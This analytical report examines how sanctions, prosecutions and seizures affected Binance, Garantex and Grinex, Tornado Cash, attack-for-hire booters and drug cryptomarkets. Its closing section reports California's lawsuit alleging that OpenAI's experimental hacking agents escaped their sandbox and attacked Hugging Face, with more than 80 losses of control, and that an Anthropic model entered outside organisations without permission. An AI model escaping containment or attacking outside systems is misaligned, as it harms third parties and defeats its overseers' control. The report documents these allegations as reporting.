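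The retreat was also less complete than the announcements suggested. The OKX prosecution went ahead, and in December 2025 the peer-to-peer exchange Paxful, which had advertised "buying without ID", pleaded guilty. According to Mayer Brown's *Virtual Currency Exchange Pleads Guilty to Criminal Charges* (2025), prosecutors considered a $112.5 million fine appropriate but reduced it to $4 million because the company could not pay more. A small exchange that expects to have spent its earnings before it is prosecuted therefore has much less to fear from a large fine than Binance had.

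*DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the Justice Department said in September 2026 that companies had used the exchange to move the money to Iran. The same month, Manhattan prosecutors applied to seize $61 million that they say came from black-market sales of Iranian oil. In October the head of the department's criminal division confirmed that it was examining whether Binance had broken the 2023 agreement or sanctions on Iran, according to the Chinese news site FintecDaily.

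International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026) also reported on 1 December that, according to company records, Binance knew of some suspicious transactions before it dismissed the executive and passed its findings to the Justice Department. Prosecutors had not charged Binance or any of its employees over the Iranian transactions when they confirmed their review in October, and the inquiry could still end without charges.

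## Sanctions on Garantex and Tornado Cash

In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange run from Moscow, and Tornado Cash, a program that hides where coins came from. American prosecutors could get a guilty plea from Binance because it had assets and customers within their reach. Garantex had little that a Western court could seize, and no company runs Tornado Cash.

The United States can sanction a target without bringing it to court. A sanction forbids Americans to deal with the target and freezes any of its property within American reach, and foreign banks that help the target may be punished too. Its effect therefore depends on how much the target needs people who obey American law.

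### Garantex and the exchange that followed it

Garantex registered in Estonia in 2019, but its founders moved the business to Moscow the same year. Estonia withdrew its licence in February 2022 because of serious failings in its money-laundering checks. That April the US Treasury sanctioned Garantex for handling more than $100 million in illicit transactions, including some for ransomware gangs and for Hydra, a huge online drug market that police closed the same year.

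Garantex kept operating for almost three years. In that time, it handled more than 70% of the cryptocurrency moving to and from sanctioned entities and places, according to TRM Labs' *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token*. The European Union did not sanction it until February 2025.

A police operation finally closed Garantex on 6 March 2025, when American and European authorities seized its web address and servers and froze more than $26 million. American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against two of its operators. Indian police arrested one of them, Aleksej Besciokov, but he died in a Delhi jail that August while awaiting extradition, according to ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils*. The State Department offered $5 million for information leading to the arrest of the other, Aleksandr Mira Serda.

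The owners had evidently prepared for the seizure. In December 2024, someone with no known history in the business had registered an exchange called Grinex in Kyrgyzstan. Within days of the raid, Garantex-linked Telegram channels were promoting Grinex, which looked and worked much like Garantex. After the kino.to raid, by contrast, a new film site took about four weeks to appear.

Grinex also credited Garantex's customers with tokens equal in value to the balances that police had frozen. The customers received these tokens almost at once, whereas American customers of Full Tilt Poker had waited nearly three years to get any of their money back. But there were few places other than Grinex to cash in the tokens, so the compensation gave Garantex's customers a reason to move there.

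The token, A7A5, is a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to keep its value at one Russian rouble. A Kyrgyz company issues it for A7, a Russian payments firm owned by Ilan Shor, a Moldovan businessman convicted of fraud, and Promsvyazbank, a state bank that serves Russia's defence industry. *A7 Investigation Letter* (Office of Senator Bennet, 2026) reports that President Putin attended the opening of an A7 branch by video in September 2025. Grinex and A7A5 had the backing of the Russian government, which the sanctions were meant to pressure, although their Kyrgyz address made them look like small foreign start-ups.

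### Grinex's business under sanctions

The US Treasury sanctioned Grinex on 14 August 2025. Sypalo (2026) calculated in *Grinex Processed $16.54B Before Suspension* that the exchange handled $16.54 billion between its launch in March 2025 and its closure in April 2026, including $9.25 billion after the sanctions. The total counts both deposits and withdrawals, so customers moved roughly half that amount through the exchange. Sypalo works for Global Ledger, which sells tracing software to companies worried about sanctions and so benefits when evasion looks large.

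Sypalo's totals can be turned into monthly averages, which show how the business changed.

| Route | Before Grinex's sanctions | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| To and from other centralised exchanges | about $650 million a month | about $170 million | −74% |
| All other routes | about $680 million a month | about $990 million | +46% |
| Total | about $1.33 billion a month | about $1.16 billion | −13% |

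Centralised exchanges such as Binance are run by companies, many of which have bank accounts, licences and staff to protect. Their dealings with Grinex fell by about three-quarters, while the rest of Grinex's business grew by nearly half. If all of that growth was business that had left the centralised exchanges, the diversion rate was about 65%, close to the two-thirds for kino.to.

The true rate could be lower. Some of the growth would probably have come anyway, because Russian demand for payments outside the banking system was rising. A third of Grinex's volume was in A7A5, and some of that may have been the operators moving tokens between their own accounts. If so, genuine business fell by more than 13%. On the other hand, some transfers on other routes may later have reached centralised exchanges indirectly, as when Huione's customers added a step before Binance.

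Crystal Intelligence, another tracing firm, calculates A7A5's net flow by subtracting transfers that merely go back and forth. *One wallet now holds 94.5% of A7A5's supply* (Curtis, 2026) found that monthly net flow peaked at $2.37 billion in March 2026, seven months after the American sanctions and after the British and EU sanctions that followed them. The sanctions may have slowed the token's growth, but they did not reverse it.

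### The theft that closed Grinex

Grinex suspended operations on 16 April 2026, saying that thieves had taken more than a billion roubles, or about $13 million. It blamed "the structures of hostile states" in a statement quoted in Meduza's *Russia-linked crypto exchange involved in sanctions evasion suspends operations after hack* (2026). The exchange gave no evidence, and the Kyiv Independent could not verify the claim (*Sanctioned Russian-linked crypto exchange halts operations after $13 million cyberattack*).

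Sypalo gives two conflicting figures for the theft, $19.4 million and $25.4 million. Either is around 2% of what Grinex handled in a month, so it is not obvious why the exchange never reopened. Curtis noticed that the thief left about $4.4 million in A7A5 untouched. That is odd for someone who wanted money, though an ordinary thief might also have left it, because there was hardly anywhere to sell that much A7A5 once Grinex had closed. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

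Net flow in the A7A5 token averaged $65.2 million a day in the 90 days before the closure and $7.8 million a day in the three months after it, a fall of 88%. A theft did more damage to the network in a day than eight months of sanctions on Grinex had. In April, just after the closure, the EU imposed another round of sanctions that banned transactions with all Russian and Belarusian cryptocurrency providers, which may have discouraged the owners from starting again.

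The owners did not cash out, though. About $470 million of A7A5 still exists, and within three weeks a single new wallet held 94.5% of the tokens on Tron, the blockchain that carries most of them. Curtis infers from the timing of transfers that one operator controls the wallet and is waiting for a chance to resume. Holders receive interest of 13% to 14% a year in new tokens, so waiting costs the operator nothing. Curtis's inference is reasonable, but the holdings would look much the same if nobody wanted to buy the tokens.

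### What took Grinex's place

Crystal's later study, *What the A7A5 stablecoin did after Grinex collapsed* (Smart, Curtis and Gorbach, 2026), names no exchange that replaced Grinex as Grinex had replaced Garantex. It found only about 250 addresses that seemed to belong to people using A7A5 in the ordinary way, with about $6 million a month passing between them.

Grinex's customers may have kept moving money through other exchanges. Two-thirds of Grinex's volume was in USDT, a stablecoin tied to the dollar that almost every exchange accepts, and nobody has published where that business went. *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* (2026), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, lists other exchanges that serve Russians, including Rapira, which is registered in Georgia and has an office in Moscow. Britain sanctioned Rapira and three others in May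 2026.

Some of Garantex's old business had gone to other offshoots. ICIJ describes a report by the Russian branch of Transparency International, whose researchers posed as a Hong Kong electronics exporter and approached Exved, a payments firm run by a Garantex founder. Exved accepted them as a customer in 30 minutes. The researchers also found MKAN Coin, a Telegram service that exchanges cryptocurrency for cash and has branches in countries from Spain to Thailand. Leaked documents linked it to a former chief executive of Garantex. Neither business publishes accounts, so the researchers could show who was behind them but not how much of Garantex's trade they had taken.

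### Whether the sanctions have worked

PISM concluded in July 2026 that sanctions on cryptocurrency were "yielding moderate results". It judged them increasingly effective against centralised businesses but much less effective against decentralised networks, and criticised governments for tending to close one channel and then wait for the next to appear. Its best example of success was a British operation in December 2024 that broke up two money-laundering networks linked to Garantex, with 84 arrests and more than £20 million seized.

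Judging by the headline numbers, the result seems worse than "moderate". DL News' *How a Russian stablecoin drove a 400% surge in sanction-dodging crypto activity* reports TRM Labs' finding that sanctions-related activity rose by 400% in 2025, with more than $72 billion passing through A7A5. PISM puts sanctions-related volume at about $158 billion, but TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Key Insights* gives that figure as the total for all illicit flows.

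Much of the increase comes from how sanctions-related activity is defined, because sanctioning more firms adds their transactions to the total, at least at first. If a payments firm handles $10 billion every year and a government sanctions it at the end of the first year, sanctions-related activity rises from zero to $10 billion in the second, even though nobody has changed what they do. PISM acknowledges that the sanctions on A7 raised the 2025 figure in this way.

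The $72 billion also includes circular transfers. Curtis found that only 19% of the A7A5 transferred in the three months after Grinex closed changed anyone's net holdings. At that ratio, the total would be less than $14 billion. The ratio was probably higher when Grinex was open and had real customers, so the true figure for 2025 lies between these two figures. Smart and colleagues also inferred from the hours of activity that the token's users were mostly in the Moscow time zone, which is hard to reconcile with A7's claims to be settling trade with Asia.

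A fairer measure would be how much the sanctions increased the fees and delays Russians faced when moving money abroad, but no such estimate seems to exist. The most direct evidence is therefore Sypalo's figure of a 13% fall in monthly volume, which suggests that the sanctions made Grinex's business more awkward but not much smaller.

### A program that nobody runs

Tornado Cash works on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. Ethereum payments are public, so anyone who knows your address can see what you earn and spend. Tornado Cash breaks the link between payer and recipient by letting many people put identical sums into a shared pool, from which each can later withdraw the same sum to a new address. If 1,000 people have each deposited one ether, Ethereum's currency, an observer who sees a withdrawal has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing whose it is. A pool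 hides each user better as more people use it.

Three programmers, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and Roman Storm, published the design of Tornado Cash in 2019. In 2020 they gave up the power to change its pools, so nobody can now alter them or switch them off. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. The Treasury had never sanctioned a program of this kind.

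The best study of what followed is *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues. They collected every deposit and withdrawal from January 2020 to December 2023 in the four ether pools, which take 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether at a time, and identified the companies that had put each transaction onto the blockchain. Because the blockchain is public, they had the complete record instead of a sample and didn't have to rely on people answering questions honestly.

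### Who stopped using Tornado Cash

Use fell at once and stayed low.

| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

New addresses are a rough guide to the variety of users, since one person can have several. TORN, a token whose owners vote on Tornado Cash's affairs, lost about 60% of its value within days of the sanctions announcement and had not recovered by the end of 2023. Its value had been rising until the day before, so the announcement apparently surprised investors.

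Brownworth and colleagues describe part of their analysis as difference-in-differences, but it compares pools of different sizes, and the sanctions covered all of them, leaving no similar unaffected group for comparison. A general slump in cryptocurrency could therefore explain some of the fall over the longer period, though it cannot easily explain such a large drop in the week of the announcement.

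Users rushed to withdraw from Tornado Cash's pools in August 2022, and then balances grew again. Compared with the average before the sanctions, the 0.1-ether pool held 154 ether more, the 1-ether pool 575 more and the 10-ether pool 1,627 more, while the 100-ether pool held 4,314 less. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that balances recovered in most pools and that Tornado Cash remained a workable way to hide payments. Three of the four pools did recover, but the 100-ether pool holds most of the money, and the combined balance was nearly 2,000 ether lower than before the sanctions.

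The baseline also makes the recovery look stronger than it was. It starts in January 2020, when the pools were new and filling up, so a balance above the average could still be well below its level just before the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues' charts show the two smallest pools returning to their earlier levels and a more lasting effect on the other two. Some of the deposits may also belong to people who no longer dare to withdraw them, which would make the crowd look bigger than it is.

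Brownworth and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall in use. The websites that made Tornado Cash easy to use went offline, and some large exchanges began to block transactions involving its addresses. Both changes would have mattered most to law-abiding users. Someone who wanted to hide their salary from acquaintances would need an exchange to turn the coins into money, and would not risk losing an account for privacy. A thief had already broken the law and had more to gain from staying hidden.

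So lawful users probably left quickly, while the most determined users stayed. The Fed's data can't prove this, because they don't show who the users were or where they lived. People outside the United States were also mostly free to keep using Tornado Cash. The pattern across the pools suggests that a mixed group stayed. The small pools, which suit individuals with modest sums, recovered best, and Brownworth and colleagues think ordinary users still found them attractive. The 100-ether pool would suit someone laundering millions, but it provides less cover as other users leave, so some large launderers may have gone elsewhere.

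The evidence for the same split is firmer for Grinex, because Sypalo could identify the centralised exchanges that pulled back. In both cases the sanctions deterred those with something to lose and left a smaller group that cared less about the law. The average transaction may well have become more harmful even as the number of transactions fell.

### The companies that kept processing its transactions

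A Tornado Cash transaction takes effect only when someone includes it in a block, a batch of transactions added to the blockchain. Since September 2022, Ethereum has randomly chosen a participant, called a validator, to propose each block. Most validators accept the best offer from specialist companies, called builders, that assemble blocks for them. Twelve builders made about 79% of the blocks in the study. If all 12 had refused Tornado Cash transactions, they could have come close to shutting it down.

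In the first year of the sanctions, several large builders included Tornado Cash transactions, and the share of blocks containing one rose. Meanwhile, six Ethereum users sued the Treasury, arguing that it had no power to sanction a program, but a federal judge ruled for the Treasury on 17 August 2023. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks were leaving out Tornado Cash transactions.

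Nobody had penalised these builders, so this is general deterrence. The ruling seems to have deterred them, although the sanctions alone had not. Before the ruling, a builder could think that the courts might strike the sanctions down. Fines on paper mills had similarly deterred other mills.

The builders' retreat made little difference to users. Brownworth and colleagues' estimates imply that about 1.4% of blocks contained a Tornado Cash transaction just before the ruling, and that the share then fell by around an eighth, though the drop is only weakly significant. Among blocks not made by two builders, Titan and Faith, the share fell by about two-thirds. Titan, which made roughly a tenth of all blocks, had included most of the transactions that the others refused.

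Titan could keep Tornado Cash usable by building only a tenth of Ethereum's blocks. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a user who had to wait for Titan would wait around two minutes on average. The music industry had the same problem with Kazaa, where the people who went on sharing songs kept them available. Brownworth and colleagues call the Tornado Cash arrangement fragile because it relied so heavily on one company. It would have been more fragile if block builders had needed a licence, but anyone may enter the market.

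The validators changed even less. The two largest, which proposed 40% of blocks, continued to accept blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions. Another group never accepted them, and none of these validators switched during the study. Any of the roughly 7,500 computers that keep copies of the blockchain could in principle have rejected such blocks, but no effort to do so appeared. Cooperation with the sanctions was strongest among users and weakened at each step away from them.

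Brownworth and colleagues attribute builders' refusal to cooperate with the sanctions to principle, because blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions paid 15% to 23% less in fees. This does not quite follow, because a builder with spare room in a block earns more by adding a transaction with even a small fee, whatever the block pays overall. Legal uncertainty explains the timing better, since many builders changed course straight after the ruling.

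### The appeal and the prosecutions

The users appealed, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ruling. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, the judges held that the law allows the Treasury to block only "property", and that a program nobody can change does not count. The Treasury lifted all its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025. Giving up control in 2020 had therefore protected the program by leaving no operator to arrest and nothing that a court would treat as anyone's property.

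If fear of the law caused most of the fall in use, users should have returned when the sanctions ended. This is hard to test because the Fed's data stop in December 2023, and the websites and exchanges that had withdrawn did not necessarily come back on the same day.

The programmers did not have the same protection. American prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and to violate sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the licensing charge and could not agree on the other two. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him, says the conviction carries up to five years in prison.

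Prosecutors want to try Storm again on the two undecided charges. They asked for an October 2026 date, but the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 because she had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal (The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026)). In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months. He appealed.

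These cases may discourage other programmers from writing similar tools, or persuade them to stay anonymous, as TrueCrypt's developers did. Nobody has measured either effect. In February 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to protect developers from prosecution over what others do with their code, so the threat may not last.

None of this affects the pools themselves. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) reported that a thief who had been inactive for two months began sending tens of millions of dollars through them in November 2026. Using Tornado Cash no longer breached any American sanction on the program, though laundering stolen money through it was still illegal.

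## What separates the actions that reduced activity from those that moved it

The sanctions on Tornado Cash cut its deposits by about three-quarters, while the sanctions on Grinex cut its monthly volume by about an eighth. The effects in the other cases vary just as widely.

| Target | What the target did | What similar suppliers or users did | Total activity | Who gained | Evidence on total activity |
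|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster, 2001 | Closed | Other networks stayed open | File-sharing continued | Kazaa, Morpheus | Weak |
| American file-sharers, 2003–08 | Mostly paid settlements | Heavy sharers on Kazaa offered far fewer files | Fell, then levelled off | BitTorrent, paid stores | Mixed |
| kino.to, 2011 | Closed | movie2k.to carried on | Former users' visits to pirate sites fell 27% | movie2k.to, kinoX.to | Strong |
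| Megaupload, 2012 | Closed | Several rivals closed or restricted downloads | Unknown, but digital film sales rose 6.5–8.5% | Film studios, new file hosts | Fairly strong for sales |
| American browser makers, 1990s | Sold weak encryption abroad | Foreign firms sold strong encryption | Unknown | Brokat, Baltimore | Weak |
| EncroChat, 2020 | Closed | Sky ECC carried on until 2021 | Unknown | Sky ECC, Anom | Weak |
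| Telegram, 2024 | Gave police more data | Unknown | Most criminals seem to have stayed | Nobody obvious | Fair |
| Listed gambling firms, 2006 | Left the United States | Private poker sites stayed | American visits fell 27% in a month | PokerStars, Full Tilt | Fair, first month only |
| Leading poker sites, 2011 | Stopped serving Americans | Smaller sites stayed | World traffic fell 22% in days | Merge, Bodog | Fair |
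| Bovada, 2024 | Left up to 14 states | Dozens of offshore sites stayed | Unknown | Perhaps licensed sportsbooks | Weak |
| Binance, 2023 | Left the United States, tightened checks | OKX went on receiving suspect money | Trading grew; illicit flows unclear | CME, MEXC | Weak |
| Garantex and Grinex, 2022–26 | Garantex reopened as Grinex | Large exchanges cut back dealings | Grinex's volume fell 13% | Unclear | Fair |
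| Tornado Cash, 2022 | Kept running, with no operator | Most block builders withdrew a year later | Deposits fell 74% | Unknown | Strong for the fall, weaker for its cause |

Nearly every target closed, left or changed its conduct, so we can learn little about the wider activity from what happened to the target. Only five rows give a percentage change in activity, and kino.to is the only case where researchers could compare the people affected with similar people elsewhere.

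### Five possible explanations

Users may find it easy to switch suppliers, as film viewers did, or hard, as poker players did. A new supplier may need only a database and a web address, or it may need thousands of customers to be useful. Some users have a licensed alternative. Some targets have more to lose, such as a share price, staff and bank accounts. An authority can act against one supplier, many at once, or a chokepoint such as a payment company.

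All five explanations come from the cases in the table, so those cases cannot also confirm them. The features tend to occur together. For example, a poker site needs many players, which makes it hard both to leave and to copy. A fairer test would use markets that are not in the table.

### Attack-for-hire websites

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are teenagers trying to knock an opponent out of an online game. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted attacks with decoy computers that pose as machines an attacker could misuse. It modelled the normal trend and seasonal pattern from June 2016 to April 2019, found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected level, and matched these to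 events. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used four sets of attack records to study two later waves of seizures.

| Event | What it hit | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums bans booter adverts, October 2016 | The main place to find a booter | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | One person | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, April 2018 | The largest booter | 21% | 3 weeks |
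| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | One person | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 7 working booters | 32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 addresses, December 2022 | 48 booters | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 addresses, May 2023 | 11 booters | No clear change | None |

Up to 2018, closing many booters seemed to work better than closing one. But the 2022 operation hit nearly seven times as many working booters as the 2018 one, and its effect was shorter. The share of the market that police closed may matter more than the number of sites. The 2018 operation removed two of the three leading booters, whereas two that claimed more than half of all attacks survived both later waves. The 2022 operation's six-week effect may also be overstated, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway.

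After the 2022 seizures, supply recovered in days but customers took weeks, so the effort of finding a substitute must have mattered even though opening a new booter was easy. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, mostly under nearly identical names. Yet the new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, and three-quarters of the IP addresses recorded at a seized site appeared only at that one. Attacks later returned to their earlier level, and Vu and colleagues could not tell whether customers had found new booters or other methods.

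Actions against chokepoints had larger effects on customers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through it switched to bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. The rest may have gone to another booter, and vDOS probably stayed profitable. The advertising ban on HackForums, an online forum for hackers, came after an FBI agent telephoned the owner. Its effect lasted 13 weeks, the longest of any event in the table. But during that time police in 13 countries also arrested 34 people in an operation against booter customers, so the ban may not have caused the whole effect.

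Evidence is mixed on whether warning customers that attacks are illegal reduces them. Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that warned people searching for booters. From December 2017 to June 2018, attacks on British addresses stopped growing while those on American addresses kept rising. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS‐attacks*, a later difference-in-differences study of seven campaigns in six other European countries, found mixed results and no clear short-term benefit. In April 2026 police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warnings to booter customers and took down 53 web addresses, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). No evaluation of that operation seems to have appeared.

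### A treaty that covered only some countries

The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime commits countries to outlaw computer attacks and help one another investigate them. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, compared denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to a summary from Hui's university, HKUST (2017), attacks fell by 11.8% on average in countries that enforced the treaty, and by up to 68.7% in those that accepted it in full. Attacks did not fall in the 12 of 23 member countries that had opted out of some provisions.

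Attacks rose in countries outside the treaty, partly because attackers chose victims there instead, according to the study. This displacement means the difference-in-differences comparison overstates the worldwide fall in attacks. HKUST's summary calls the deterrent effect of piecemeal enforcement "ambiguous at best".

The result is better evidence about the reach of enforcement than about the size of its effect. Countries that opted out of the duty to preserve computer data for foreign investigators seem not to have benefited. Posts that Hui and colleagues collected from a hacker forum also suggest that reach matters. One user advised others to connect through a country whose authorities will not cooperate. But most of the posts date from after the study period, and other users boasted that nobody ever got caught.

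Countries also chose whether to join, and those that did may already have been improving their police. Hui and colleagues tried to allow for this by collecting each country's own cybercrime laws, which 46 countries had introduced without ratifying the treaty. Two of those researchers, Wang and Kim, had earlier estimated in *Cyber Attacks* (2009) that joining cut attacks originating in a country by 16% to 25%. Their data covered 62 countries over almost the same years, so the estimate adds little independent support.

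### Drug markets after Operation Onymous

Cryptomarkets are websites that work like eBay for illegal drugs, with hidden servers, payment in bitcoin and customer ratings. After American police closed the first, Silk Road, in October 2013, the number of dealers doubled on one rival site in six weeks and more than quadrupled on another. In November 2014 police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several markets at once in Operation Onymous, which led to 17 arrests.

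Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five large markets, three of which the operation closed, using customer reviews as a proxy for sales. Sales fell for about nine weeks, then recovered, and were about twice their earlier level two months after the raids. The number of listings on the two surviving markets stayed stable and prices did not rise.

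Since drugs were still on sale at the same price, a shortage cannot explain the fall. Buyers and dealers were probably frightened. Fewer new dealers signed up on the surviving markets, and buyers bought from fewer sellers. This is general deterrence across a whole market, but it lasted only a couple of months.

Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling under a recognisable name on a surviving market after four weeks and 8% after 12. By comparison, 75% of dealers who had sold only on the surviving markets were still active after four weeks. More of the displaced dealers may have moved than these figures suggest, because the researchers could match only similar names and dealers had good reason to change theirs after the police seized the markets' records. Sales rebounded, so other dealers, or the same ones under new names, must soon have replaced those who disappeared.

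Décary-Hétu and Giommoni worked from one volunteer's incomplete copies of the sites, so they described trends instead of running statistical tests. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* used a larger dataset, covering 39 markets over two years, and tested for a break in the trend. The number of dealers dropped by 627 after Onymous and by 910 after Evolution, the larger of the two survivors, later closed. Evolution's closure was not a police operation. By then it had about 72% of sales on the markets that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni followed, so the larger drop may reflect its size.

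### Which explanations survive

How much a firm has to lose best predicts how the firm itself behaves. Listed gambling companies left America, large exchanges cut their dealings with Grinex, and browser makers obeyed the export rules, while private poker sites and film-linking sites carried on. Suppliers with little to lose mostly tried to get out of the authorities' reach. Between the 2022 and 2023 seizures, the share of targeted booter addresses that operators had registered in the United States fell from 88% to 69%, though the second figure covers only 13 addresses. An earlier study by Décary-Hétu found that police raids had no significant effect on the groups that leak films and software online. Bovada is an exception, since it left several states even though those states could do little to it.

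The same feature predicts total activity badly. The listed firms left in 2006, yet nobody knows how many of their customers stopped gambling.

The effort of switching is a better explanation. It is consistent with the steep drop in poker in 2011 and the smaller one after kino.to closed, and its effect is directly visible in the booter data. But it mostly explains how long a drop lasts. Booter customers and drug buyers found substitutes within about two months, and kino.to's users began to return after five weeks. The best candidates for a lasting reduction are poker and Tornado Cash, where a service is worth less to each user when others leave. Only these two cases suggest that this loss of value makes a reduction last. Poker was already losing popularity, and nobody has measured where Tornado Cash's former users went.

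The cases still support low entry costs as a reason why activity comes back. Booters reopened in hours, Grinex replaced Garantex within days, and kinoX.to took four weeks to appear. But there is no case here of a market where activity stayed down because entry was expensive. File hosting comes closest, because a host must rent a lot of equipment, but new hosts still entered the market faster after Megaupload closed.

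The evidence that licensed alternatives help reduce illegal activity comes mostly from piracy. In the Netherlands, music piracy fell when streaming arrived, while film piracy rose. British viewers turned to lawful services when courts blocked many piracy sites at once. The evidence from gambling is much weaker, because licensed betting in America may have added to offshore betting instead of replacing it. Booters and drug markets have no close lawful substitute, and activity in both recovered after enforcement. The lack of substitutes could explain that recovery, but so could the low cost of starting a new service or market.

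Broad actions had longer effects than narrow ones when they covered most of the market, as in the 2018 booter seizures and probably Onymous. Leaving out a few suppliers or countries can undo much of the benefit. For example, a single block builder with a tenth of the market kept Tornado Cash usable, and attackers turned to countries outside the cybercrime treaty. Narrow action against a leader looks weakest. According to the security consultancy S-RM (2025), after police disrupted the ransomware gang LockBit in 2024, rivals quickly took its market share and attacks kept rising, but S-RM also argues that the disruption spared potential victims while the gang rebuilt.

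Chokepoints seem to work best against mildly interested customers, such as the vDOS users who would not bother to pay in bitcoin. Committed suppliers found ways around the chokepoints, as the poker companies did with sham shops.

A sixth explanation, customers' fear of losing their money or their purchase, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Thefts hurt both Binance and Grinex faster than legal action had. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), an online experiment, compared attacks on a market's ratings with attacks on its deliveries. Disrupting only some deliveries made the market less efficient and cut sellers' earnings. This result comes from an experimental market, and deliberately making a real illegal market less reliable could also harm the people who use it.

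### Famous targets and missing entrants

Authorities tend to choose large targets. Before the 2022 seizures, researchers helping the police ranked booters by number of daily attacks so that officers could close the biggest. The drug market Archetyp had more than half a million users when police closed it in 2025, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market*. Choosing large targets biases the evidence in two ways.

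A supplier at its peak is likely to shrink even without enforcement. Binance's peak share of bitcoin trading was unusually high for reasons unrelated to the criminal case, so some decline was coming anyway. Large targets are also more likely to have assets that a court can reach, so the results of actions against them may not apply to a small operator with a rented server.

Enforcement's failures are easier to notice than its successes, because a closed site's replacement attracts users and news coverage, while someone who decides not to open one attracts neither. If a raid scares off six of ten people planning to launch a successor, observers see four new sites and conclude that enforcement does not work. The booter records show a little of this effect. After the first wave of seizures, 23 of the 48 booters never returned. Two operators openly gave up, advertising their code for sale or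 looking for freelance work, and the others left without an announcement.

Other biases can make enforcement look more effective than it is, including the short periods that many studies cover and the practice of matching events to falls in activity. Collier and colleagues' timeline shows 12 court cases, closures and police actions during the period they modelled, but only five coincided with a significant fall. Anyone who heard about only those five would think that enforcement almost always worked.

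New entrants are the hardest group to count. Collier and colleagues recorded each week which known booters had closed or reopened, but they searched for new ones only at irregular intervals, so they did not analyse how many appeared.

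## Legal action against frontier AI firms up to December 2026

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a hack of Hugging Face that OpenAI's software had carried out in July. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, at least eight states were already suing the company over harm they say ChatGPT does to its users. California's case instead concerns what a frontier AI firm does inside its own laboratory.

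### The break-in and the suit

In July OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks without a person directing each step, in a sandbox meant to keep them away from outside systems. Some of them reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

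The state accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public by saying that it tested such models under strict control. According to the state, the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community at large, because its tests put any computer connected to the internet at risk.

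OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company then refused to give details of every incident, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are allegations that OpenAI has not yet answered in court.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the risky ones. The state is also asking for repayment of people's losses and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only the 80 incidents, the two OpenAI companies the state has sued would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted every Californian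 who relied on a misleading promise, they could owe billions. An order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than a $400,000 penalty.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The objection has some merit, because an Anthropic model also got into three outside organisations without permission, and California does not appear to have sued Anthropic. But it answers only part of the case, because events at other labs have no bearing on whether OpenAI misled people about its safeguards or withheld records.

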